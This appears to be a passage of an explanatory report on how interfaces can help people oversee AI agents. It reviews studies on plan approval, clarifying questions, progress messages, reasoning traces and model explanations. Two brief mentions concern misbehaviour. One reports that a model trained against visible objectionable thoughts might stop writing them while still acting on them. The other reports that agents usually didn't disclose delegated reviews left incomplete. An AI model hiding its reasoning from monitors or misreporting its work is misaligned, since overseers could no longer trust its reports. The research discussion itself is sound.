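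In a separate study, Deng and colleagues let 24 people switch freely between the graph, the direct text and the story. Twenty used the direct text to check details such as the direction of an effect. The story helped some people make sense of unfamiliar subjects, but seven said that its characters, plot or style distracted them. Both kinds of text connected causes to outcomes, so neither study shows how much those connections help compared with a plain list of facts. But the studies give a designer little reason to add characters or a plot to the teacher's account, since she would mainly use it to check one price.

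## What should users see before, during and after an agent's run?

Designers have to decide when to show the teacher something as well as what to show her. An accurate account of the aquarium booking can save her 300 dollars if she reads it before the agent pays, but a week later it only explains the surcharge.

| Moment | What the teacher could see | What she can still change | What attention it costs |
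|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | A plan to approve, or a question about where her pupils live | Everything | Effort up front, some of it on details that turn out not to matter |
| During the run | A progress message, or a note that the agent chose resident tickets | Steps the agent hasn't taken yet, and earlier ones it can undo | Staying nearby or breaking off from other work |
| After the run | A report with both possible totals | The order, if the agent stopped before paying | One reading, at a time that suits her |

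### Approving a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can catch an agent's mistakes by checking its plan. The 248 participants used an agent for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. About half could edit the agent's plan before it started. Independently of this, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan.

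Three of the six original plans were correct and three had flaws. On a five-point scale, the plans averaged 3.8 when nobody could edit them, and 3.6 and 3.7 in the two groups that could. Participants' edits made all three correct plans worse. For example, the agent set an alarm correctly for 95 percent of people who had no control over the agent, but for only 75 percent of those who could edit the plan and nothing else.

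Editing did help with one flawed plan, which put two currency exchanges into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped an exchange. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, and only 10 to 13 percent did with editing.

Most participants used the editor, but they had trouble telling which plans needed editing. Whether or not they could edit, participants judged the plans correctly only about half the time, where a correct judgment meant trusting a correct plan or distrusting a flawed one. No more than 27 percent of any group distrusted the flawed plans. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". People who could edit the plans were less confident in them, but no better at judging them.

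A correct plan doesn't guarantee a correct result. Of the 717 cases with a top-rated plan, 235 failed, and in about half of these the agent chose the right action but gave it a wrong value. The teacher's agent made the same kind of mistake, and approving a step such as "Fill in the booking form" would not have revealed it.

Approving individual actions helped most with a trip to Japan, the only task where correcting actions made a significant difference to success. On that task, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the plan was fixed, the success rate was 23 percent for people who could correct the agent's actions and 6 percent for those who couldn't. Both kinds of involvement increased people's workload. Editing plans raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking actions raised effort.

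The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how often current agents fail. A newer model would probably write better plans, so users would have fewer errors to fix but just as many chances to introduce new ones. Errors in a plausible plan will probably still be hard to spot.

### Answering questions first

An agent can also ask for a missing fact. The teacher could answer "Do all your pupils live in the state?" without evaluating a plan or knowing anything about ticket prices.

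*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines when people want such questions. The researchers, mostly at Apple, first reviewed nine existing agents and interviewed eight specialists in AI or interface design. They then ran a *Wizard-of-Oz* study, in which twenty employees of a large technology company typed requests to what they thought was an agent, while a researcher in another room controlled the mouse and keyboard. Participants either booked holiday accommodation or shopped online. The researcher carried out some tasks correctly and made deliberate mistakes in others. The tasks included ambiguous requests, purchases and messages to other people.

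Participants disagreed about what the agent should do with an ambiguous request. Some were happy for it to guess when the options hardly differed, while others wanted it to stop and ask, especially when they were still exploring. One worried about being taken to the wrong product and not realizing that another existed, as happened to the teacher with the second child price. People with a specific goal generally wanted the agent to finish the job and come back to them at the end.

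According to MacDailyNews' *Apple studies what real users expect from AI agents* (2026), people wanted more explanations and pauses on unfamiliar websites, even when little was at stake. They wanted more control over purchases, account changes and messages to others. They quickly lost trust in an agent that made assumptions without telling them.

These are preferences, and the study didn't measure whether questions prevented mistakes. The researchers also knew where the ambiguities were because they had planned them, whereas a real agent has to notice an ambiguity before it can ask about it. The teacher's agent had both child prices at line 4 but didn't ask about them.

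The timing of the question matters too. Participants suggested the agent could ask before it starts browsing, when it presents a plan, or when it reaches the ambiguous step. The teacher's agent had no particular reason to ask about residency until it opened the price page, and by then she might have been teaching a class.

Some participants suggested that the agent could answer such questions itself from what it knows about the user, such as their city or calendar, if the user had given permission. The agent could reasonably infer where the pupils live from the school's address, but it would get the price wrong for a class with pupils from both sides of the state line.

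### Messages while the agent works

The simplest thing to show during a run is a progress message. In *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, the design researcher Victor Yocco describes an insurance company whose agent assessed accident claims while the screen displayed only "Calculating Claim Status". Customers couldn't tell whether the agent had read the police report they uploaded. The company replaced the message with three others, about assessing the photos, reviewing the report and checking the policy. The wait was just as long, but Yocco says customers regained confidence.

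He recommends that designers and engineers choose the messages by mapping the agent's process and marking each point where it makes a judgement instead of following a fixed rule. The insurance agent logged more than 50 events per claim. The team hid technical ones, such as contacting a backup server, and kept those that could affect the payout. Designers can then watch people think aloud as they use the agent, and note each time someone asks "Why did it do that?" or "Is it stuck?"

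Yocco gives no figures, and regained confidence isn't evidence of better understanding. Pu and colleagues cite research on the *labour illusion*, which found that visible signs of work can make people rate a result more highly even if it is no better. A customer who sees "Reviewing police report" learns what the agent is doing, but not what it concluded or whether it missed something. "Comparing ticket prices" would have accurately described what the teacher's agent was doing, but it would have made the answer look more reliable than it was. A message such as "Using resident prices for all 50 children" would have shown her something she could correct.

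### Sidecar

Even a useful message helps only if somebody reads it. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents every day and found that the wait itself was a problem, because agents often took a few minutes, which was too long to sit and watch but too short to do much else. Ten of the 12 often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the traces illegible. A participant without a technical background said, "I don't know what it's doing", and simply trusted it.

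The researchers built Sidecar, a second chat panel beside the agent's own. A language model reads the conversation, the trace and the unfinished work, and lists two kinds of suggestion in small text:

- *Decisions* are choices the agent has made that the user's request left open, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs.
- *Directions to explore* are possibilities the user hasn't considered, such as keeping track of guests' allergies.

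Clicking a suggestion shows more detail and the evidence behind it. Users can discuss the suggestion in the panel or prepare an instruction for the main agent. Sidecar can't change the main agent's work by itself, which made participants feel free to try half-formed ideas.

Sixteen people then tested Sidecar. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools, and each person did one task with Sidecar and one without. They rated 11 statements on a seven-point scale. The table gives the median ratings for seven of those statements.

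| Rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| My attention drifted away while waiting | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.018 |
| I considered alternatives I wouldn't have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
| I made more progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.004 |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.005 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.268 |
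| I noticed choices I had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |

The computer's logs support what people said about their attention. People spent 13 percent of the waiting time in other browser tabs when they had Sidecar, compared with 35 percent when they didn't.

The evidence that Sidecar improves understanding is weaker. People's ratings of how well they understood the agent, and of whether they noticed choices they hadn't asked for, did not rise significantly, though a study of sixteen people may be too small to detect a modest improvement. In interviews, six participants said Sidecar helped them discover an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One of them realized from the panel what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person had not understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen.

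Mental demand doubled. Participants didn't mind thinking harder about the task itself, but they also had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead, but new suggestions kept arriving while they were still following up on the last one. A designer who didn't write code didn't find decisions about algorithms useful and would rather have known where the agent got its spacing and fonts.

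Each task lasted only about 15 minutes, and five participants said that novelty had added to their interest, so they may pay less attention to the panel after a month. The study didn't separate the effect of the listed decisions from the effect of having a second chat, so it can't show how well a list of decisions would work on its own.

### Seeing the paths not taken

A report after the run can include what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call this kind of display an Agentic Path Map, and they tested one on questions about data. Analysts who study the same data can reach different results because they make different reasonable choices, such as which other factors to adjust for. For example, the researchers took nine analyses of whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Experts considered all nine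 defensible, but some found that having children increased affairs and others found that it reduced them.

Forty-eight people with some knowledge of statistics each worked on two questions. For each question, they first marked their best guess and a range of plausible values on a scale. For one question, they then saw a single analysis by an AI agent, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with a grid of the choices behind each result. After seeing the analyses, they marked their best guess and range again.

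The table shows how the results differed when people saw several analyses instead of one. The last column gives the probability, according to the researchers' statistical model, that the effect was in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Difference with several analyses | Probability of predicted direction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weight of advice given to an extreme result | 0.28 lower | 99.9% |
| Distance of final guess from the middle result | 0.95 standard units smaller | 96% |
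| Width of plausible range, as a share of the scale | 0.02 wider | 74% |
| Review time | 138 seconds longer | 100% |
| Intrinsic load (1–9) | 0.67 higher | 99% |
| Extraneous load (1–9) | 0.41 higher | 95% |
| Germane load (1–9) | 0.18 higher | 82% |

Weight of advice measures how far people move towards advice. If someone's first guess is 0 and the extreme result is 10, a weight 0.28 lower leaves their final guess 2.8 points further from 10. The alternatives had a substantial effect, but people took over two minutes longer and found both the material and its presentation more demanding. The increase in germane load, the useful effort of learning, was small and uncertain.

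The prediction that people would become less sure of their answer had the least support. The ranges they considered plausible were hardly wider after they saw conflicting analyses than after they saw only one. Showing people alternatives may therefore correct their best guess without making them suitably cautious.

The size of the main effect partly reflects the design, because the single analysis was always an extreme one. An agent's only answer will often be nearer the middle and so mislead people less. The researchers also excluded very high and very low weights of advice, although they had not planned to. A guess closer to the middle result isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because none of the nine analyses is known to be right. The teacher, by contrast, can tell which total is right once she sees both.

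Participants rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific factor or statistical model to change. This is evidence against relying on users to question a single answer. But a user who sees several answers may simply pick the one she likes. One participant chose the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs, and a teacher with a tight budget might be tempted to settle on 750 dollars.

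Seeing nine analyses instead of three made less difference than seeing several instead of one. Going from three to nine lowered the weight of advice by a further 0.08 and added 26 seconds of review time. Intrinsic load rose by 0.35 and extraneous load by 0.11, while germane load fell by 0.17. With 24 people in each group, all of these estimates are compatible with no difference. For example, the plausible values for review time range from 64 seconds shorter to 115 seconds longer.

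Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a small sample of analyses is a promising compromise. It would give users less to read, but wouldn't necessarily reduce the computing needed. The study's sample was the three analyses with the lowest, middle and highest results, and an agent would have to run all nine to identify them.

### Saying which agent did what

Many agents pass parts of a job to other agents, called sub-agents. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that explanations should label each step with the sub-agent that carried it out and that sub-agent's role. In their example, a company asks an agent to handle the publicity for a new product. A "Curator" collects news coverage of competitors, a "Co-Author" drafts letters to journalists, and a "Creator" writes the press release. The user can use the labels to decide what to check, such as the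 Curator's sources or whether the Co-Author's letters express what she meant.

Without labels, users may think one agent made the decision and not realize that the sub-agents disagreed. But showing that several agents were involved can make users too trusting. They may treat agreement between agents as confirmation, or trust a step more because a "specialist" did it. Jang and Sundar therefore also want users to be told how the sub-agents worked together, including whether they were independent and how they settled disagreements.

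Suppose one sub-agent had looked up the aquarium's prices, another had filled in the form, and a third had checked the total but seen only the order page. The third agent would have confirmed only that the sum was right for resident tickets, so the message "Three agents confirmed the price of 750 dollars" would reassure the teacher too much. It would be more useful to tell the teacher "The checking agent had no information about where your pupils live" than to name the agent's role.

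Jang and Sundar's article is a position paper without experiments, so we don't yet know whether labels would improve users' judgement. Labels would probably help most when the main agent reports work that a sub-agent did. In the code reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, agents that had delegated an incomplete review usually didn't disclose the gap. A label would at least show users which sub-agent's record to check.

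Jang and Sundar also say that users benefit most from seeing the planned steps and the division of labour before the run, when they can still change them, and from hearing about uncertainty during or after it. They add that an explanation during the run needs a control that lets users act on it. They criticize ChatGPT's agent mode for not letting users instruct the agent during the run, although users can pause it or take over the browser.

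### Asking first or showing afterwards

None of these studies directly compares asking users first with showing them the alternatives afterwards. He and colleagues compared control over the plan with control over the actions, Pu and colleagues compared Sidecar with no Sidecar, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared one finished analysis with several. Cheng and colleagues recorded what people said they preferred. A direct comparison would have to give the same tasks to a group using each approach, count the wrong results, and measure the time people spent on questions and reports and the time they took to return to what they were doing.

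Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues favour showing alternatives afterwards where possible, because questions about every open choice would interrupt the user too often. The agent also has more information by then. At the start, it might ask the teacher about the day, the time of entry, a guided tour, annual passes and residency. Once it has looked up the prices, it can leave out the choices that don't affect the total and put the 300-dollar difference first. The teacher also doesn't have to imagine what each answer would lead to.

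But showing alternatives afterwards works only if the user can still choose between them. Yocco bases his advice on how serious an action is and whether anyone can undo it. A minor, reversible action, such as renaming a file, needs only a log entry. For a serious but reversible action, the agent can go ahead, notify the user and offer an undo button. Before a serious, irreversible action, such as deleting a server, the agent should stop, explain what it intends to do and ask for permission. Designers have to judge carefully which actions can be undone. Yocco's table lists sending a draft to a client as reversible, but an undo button doesn't help once the client has read the draft.

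The aquarium booking involves both kinds of action. Looking up prices and filling in the form commit the teacher to nothing, so the agent can do both without asking, and can even try each child ticket to see the total. It should then stop before the payment, give her both totals and ask how many of her pupils live in the state. This interrupts her only once, and she can answer hours later if the prices stay the same.

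Some jobs have no such pause. If the teacher asks the agent to negotiate a group discount by email, every message commits her to something, and the agent can't send the aquarium two versions to see which works better, so it has to ask her beforehand about anything she couldn't take back.

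## Do people judge AI answers better when they see the reasoning?

When the agent stops before the payment, its interface could also show the teacher how it arrived at 750 dollars. Many AI products display some form of the model's reasoning, and users may read it to decide whether to believe the answer. Seeing the reasoning helps only if it makes users better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

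### What products display

The maker of a product often rents its model from another company and can show users only the reasoning that this company sends. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, describes three settings:

- *Summarized* returns a summary of the reasoning, which a different model writes.
- *Omitted* returns no reasoning text.
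- *Updates*, still in beta, returns only the short progress messages that some models write between tool calls, such as "Editing auth.py to add the refresh call."

None of these settings returns the raw chain of thought. The newest models omit the reasoning by default, so developers who keep the default have no reasoning to show users. Some models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

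Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. In mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. Commenters in the online discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* quote the Claude 4 system card as saying that about 5 percent of thought processes were long enough to need summarizing. They noticed that later cards no longer included that statement.

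OpenAI doesn't return its hosted models' raw reasoning to developers either. Developers can ask for a summary, but a reply in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* confirmed that the older o3 model sometimes left it out, particularly when the request included tools. Users of agents were therefore the most likely to get no summary. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that people who run its downloadable gpt-oss models themselves get the raw reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also reveals its complete reasoning, which is why so many of the experiments use it.

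### Why providers hide the raw text

Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", though the guide doesn't specify the misuse. It also says that leaving the reasoning out altogether lets the answer start sooner. This doesn't lower the price, because customers pay for the full reasoning whether or not they see any of it.

The essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* sets out OpenAI's reasons in 2024 for not making its model's chain of thought public. OpenAI wanted to read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. If the text were public, the company would be under pressure to train objectionable thoughts out of it, and the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Without that training, the text could contain unsafe material. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since competitors can use a model's reasoning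 to train a cheaper model to imitate it.

The essay still argues for more disclosure, because doctors, lawyers and programmers act on these models' answers and outsiders have no way to check whether a summary matches the reasoning it replaces. It proposes different levels of access, with full reasoning for researchers and for companies that use AI in critical work. This would partly address OpenAI's concern, because auditors could read the reasoning without it being made public. But the essay offers no evidence that ordinary users would judge answers better with the full text, which would need to be tested in experiments.

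### Before reasoning models

Before these models existed, researchers already had reason to doubt that seeing the reasoning would help. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. The title refers to the hope that a person and an AI together would do better than either alone, which they often don't. In the same year, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos) reported that overreliance can be reduced by *cognitive forcing functions*, which are design features that make people think about a problem before they accept the AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first.

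### Judging answers that are too hard to check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the kinds of reasoning that chatbots display. They wanted readers who could follow an explanation but not easily solve the problem, so they recruited high school graduates and gave them questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

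Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the full reasoning, a summary of it, another model's after-the-fact argument for the answer, and arguments for and against the answer. *False trust* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The table adds the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which shows how well people told them apart.

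| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | False trust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

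In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw an AI's full reasoning accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw none, but many more right ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw a two-sided explanation did. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right from wrong, and that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuaded people without informing them. The paper's introduction also claims that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. The researchers attribute this to that group's limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

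The two-sided explanation's one advantage in the table is that people who saw it accepted the smallest share of wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap with the answer-only group could easily be chance, and the main text reports no significance tests. The evidence is somewhat firmer that people accepted more right answers when they saw the full reasoning, a rise of nearly 15 points.

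Another part of the data gives stronger evidence of persuasion. After each problem, participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages imply that when participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted about 89 percent of the right answers and 84 percent of the wrong ones, compared with about 53 percent and 22 percent when they found it unhelpful. Participants who felt they understood the reasoning therefore barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, while those who couldn't make sense of it were often right to be suspicious. But the ratings came after the judgements, so people may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already decided to believe it.

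Half of the answers were deliberately wrong, far more than a user of a current model would see on school mathematics. The whole session was meant to take about 20 minutes, so few participants could have read long reasoning closely. The experiment probably gives a fair picture of how people skim reasoning in a chat window, but not of what a patient reader could get from it.

### Visual puzzles and legal reasoning

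Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared explanations with the probabilities that the AI assigned to each possible answer. In one experiment, 100 people each worked on ten puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a visual pattern. Twenty worked alone. The other 80 saw an AI's answer, which was right for six puzzles and wrong for four, and 60 of them also saw a written explanation, the probabilities, or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that affected the answer.

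The researchers define *recovery* as rejecting a wrong AI answer and choosing the right one. People shown written explanations recovered from 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5 percent for people shown probabilities. An earlier version of the paper treated results like these as part of a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations raise confidence and reliance but can undermine performance.

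The August 2026 revision withdraws much of this. When the researchers tested the four AI-supported groups together, the differences in recovery gave *p* = 0.055. If the kind of help made no difference, differences at least this large would still appear in about 5.5 percent of experiments, slightly above the usual limit of 5 percent. The figures of 16.2 and 37.5 percent are also the lowest and highest of four, and comparing only the extremes makes a difference look more reliable than it is. Each percentage comes from 20 people and 80 wrong answers. The experiment was too small to establish whether the formats differ or work equally well.

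Another problem with the comparison is that the two groups saw answers from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers with written explanations, while DCNet produced the answers with probabilities. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

The AI's answer itself clearly helped. People working alone solved 24.6 percent of the puzzles, while the groups with AI solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, with no significant differences among those groups. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have solved 60 percent.

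The results were quite different for 80 people who answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. ChatGPT-5 supplied an answer to each question, and again six of the ten were right.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Recovery from wrong answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
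| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In this study, the AI's explanations led people to use more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. Only the people who saw explanations did better than the AI alone, though they still failed to correct more than half of its errors. Their overall accuracy was higher than each other group's by a statistically significant margin. The evidence on correcting wrong answers is harder to assess because the paper reports the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

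Probabilities were little use on the LSAT questions because the model usually gave its chosen answer a very high probability, whether or not it was right. They were more informative on the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer, but no group worked with this rule. It would have scored 69.5 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for the people who saw the probabilities. The rule would have followed the AI's right answers more often than those people did (95.0 percent of the time, compared with 75.8) but recovered from fewer of its wrong answers (31.2 percent, compared with 37.5), so the whole gain came from following right answers.

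### Making the reasoning easier to read

Readers may rate raw reasoning poorly because of how it is presented, since it can run to thousands of words and include repeated checks and abandoned attempts. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people each rate one of four kinds of reasoning on a five-point scale. The raw text from DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 3.4 across the questions on predictability, clarity and faithfulness. Summaries scored about 4.5, and short traces that an algorithm had built from the relevant facts scored highest. People also rated the raw text as more mentally demanding than the summaries (4.65 versus 2.87).

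These results are ratings, and nobody had to decide whether an answer was right. The false-trust experiment suggests that how helpful people find a format can differ from how well it helps them judge answers. Its participants also rated the full reasoning as the least helpful format, yet they judged answers as accurately with it as with any other. They accepted wrong answers most often when they saw the one-sided argument, which was rated helpful in 83 percent of responses.

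In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried reorganizing the reasoning instead of shortening it. Their software uses a second model to sort DeepSeek-R1's text into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and settling on a final answer. Users see a one-sentence summary of each phase, as blocks or along a timeline, and can click through to the original text. One of the 18 participants compared the raw text to "a book without chapters".

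Each participant used the raw text and both visual versions, with a different problem each time. With the visual versions, they wrote better summaries of the model's strategy and found the work easier. The reduction in overall workload was significant for the blocks. The visual versions also helped them estimate much more accurately how much of the reasoning was checking. Their typical error was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for the raw text, but the display showed them that share directly.

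Participants judged the answers about equally well in all three formats. Seventeen of 18 were correct with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. One problem asked how many hair clips someone sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second. Most people can work that out faster than they can read the model's reasoning, so a display could hardly improve their judgements. The study shows that structure can help people understand a model's reasoning, but not whether it would help them catch more errors.

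### Making people think first

If people skim the reasoning and accept the answer, a product could ask for their own answer before showing the AI's. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then could change their answers after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. They were right 37.0 percent of the time at first, 49.8 percent after the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence stayed about the same after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve at that step.

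The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. If that held for these puzzles, participants would have done far better by accepting every answer it gave. People who answer first may therefore hold on to their own answer too firmly. But the experiment can't show that answering first was the cause, because it had no group that saw the AI's answer straight away.

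Other ways of slowing people down seem to involve the same trade-off. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo, Wan and Anderson, who tested several interventions for people using advice from language models. The interventions reduced overreliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance, meaning that people accepted fewer wrong answers without getting better at telling which ones were wrong. Such an intervention may still be worthwhile before an expensive purchase, but in a tool that people use 50 times a day, they would probably start typing anything to get past the question.

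### Does reasoning help when it is cheap to check?

One proposed way to reconcile these results is that an explanation helps when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes most people a long time, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes less than a minute. An explanation that gives the factors lets a reader confirm an answer she would have struggled to find herself. She gains little from an explanation if she could solve the problem just as fast, or if she can't check the explanation and has to take it on trust.

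This fits several of the findings. The hair-clip problem was too easy for an explanation to matter. In the visual puzzles, a reader has to translate sentences about shapes and rows back into a picture before she can check them, which may be as much work as solving the puzzle. An LSAT explanation and the argument it discusses are both in words, so she can compare them directly. Cohen and colleagues proposed much the same account in the earlier version of their paper, in terms of the load on visual memory. The heatmaps needed no translation but still brought no significant gain. A heatmap shows which parts of the picture affected the answer, but it gives the reader no claim to test.

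Sources seem to help for a related reason. They give the reader something outside the model's own text to compare the answer with. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

Other results fit less well. Human experts also explained the same kind of LSAT questions in words, but their explanations helped much less than the AI's. The experts' explanations may have been shorter or skipped steps, which would have made them harder to check, but nobody measured that.

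The false-trust experiment allows a closer test, because participants rated each problem before judging the answer. The table shows how often they judged correctly.

| Participant's rating of the problem | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary | Argument for | For and against |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Knows the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it given more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
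| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

As the hypothesis predicts, people who already knew the answer did no better with an explanation. People who might have solved the problem did better with every kind of explanation, though only slightly with the summary, perhaps because it left out the steps they could have checked. But people who couldn't solve the problem also improved. That fits the hypothesis if they could follow steps they couldn't have produced, but a lack of improvement would also have fit if the steps were beyond them, so this table can't really confirm the hypothesis. The groups are also small, and people who claimed to know the answer had to give it before they saw the AI's, which may have affected their judgement.

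To test the hypothesis in a way that could refute it, researchers would have to measure the effort of checking an explanation separately from whether the explanation helps. They could time one group solving each problem and another group checking each explanation, use those times to predict which explanations will help, and then run the experiment with new participants. None of these studies did this.

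The aquarium booking also shows that reasoning can be easy to check without helping the user catch an error. The agent's one line of reasoning was that the children are 7 to 9, so the child price applies. The teacher can quickly confirm this, and because it is true, it gives her a reason to accept the wrong total. "The agent assumed that all 50 children live in the state" is just as quick to check, but she would find that it is false. The explanation should therefore include a statement that she can check and that is likely to be false if the answer is wrong. The agent's reasoning didn't contain one, so summarizing it or improving its layout wouldn't have helped.

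## When does a simplified explanation mislead?

An explanation can be true and still mislead, like the agent's remark about the children's ages. Some researchers conclude that nobody should rely on simplified explanations of complicated models when the stakes are high. Others reply that scientists simplify all the time, and knowingly include things that are false.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to a common way of explaining a *black box*, a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Developers train a second, simpler model to imitate the black box and present the imitation as the explanation. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

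1. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation and throw the model away.
2. So if they still need the model, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.
3. Wherever the two differ, the explanation is wrong about the model.
4. Users can't tell which cases those are, so they shouldn't trust the explanation, or the model it explains, with high-stakes decisions.

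An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and a judge doesn't know whether it is wrong about the case in front of her. Rudin wants developers to build models that people can read directly. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret program that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, but she reports that three rules based only on a person's age and number of past crimes predict new arrests equally well.

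The argument counts against explanations that are supposed to hold for every case, such as "The agent buys the cheapest ticket," but not against every short statement. "The agent chose the resident ticket" is incomplete and far simpler than the agent, but it is faithful.

Rudin's remedy is also only partly available for agents, because no set of three rules can find its way around an unfamiliar website. But a designer could apply it to part of the job. Once the agent has found the prices, ordinary software can work out the weekday total:

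total = 12 × resident children + 18 × non-resident children + 25 × adults

This formula can't produce a total until somebody enters the number of resident children, so the software would have had to ask the teacher.

### The reply from science

The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) calls such a deliberate distortion an *idealization*. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related, so leaving them out helps people see what does matter. At high pressure the law fails, and physicists use a different one.

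Sullivan reports that Fleisher defended AI explanation methods, including LIME, along these lines in 2022. LIME imitates a model's behaviour around a single decision with a simple weighted sum. The model doesn't calculate that way, but LIME may still correctly show a loan applicant that her high debt was the main cause of the rejection. If so, the explanation correctly answers the applicant's question even though, as Rudin says, it is wrong about the model.

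Some idealizations mislead. Sullivan describes how the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled nitrogen pollution in 2021. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres and that nitrogen from farms spread much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and they later removed the assumption.

Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows what methods like LIME aim for, not whether they achieve it. She suggests tests that could settle this. Let *b*(*x*) be the black box's output for input *x*, and *e*(*x*) the output that the explanation predicts. The stricter test on overall behaviour requires

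*b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every *x*.

Another test removes features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that the decision stays the same. If *X* is the full set of features, then

*b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*) for every set *Y* of supposedly irrelevant features.

LIME and SHAP fail the test on overall behaviour. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best explanation method only approached 85 percent agreement. She knew of no experiment that had run the removal test, but other researchers have constructed cases in which LIME and SHAP failed to show the feature that mattered most. An explanation could pass a looser version of either test by being right often enough. That may suit a developer looking for bugs, but an applicant wants to know the actual reason she was rejected.

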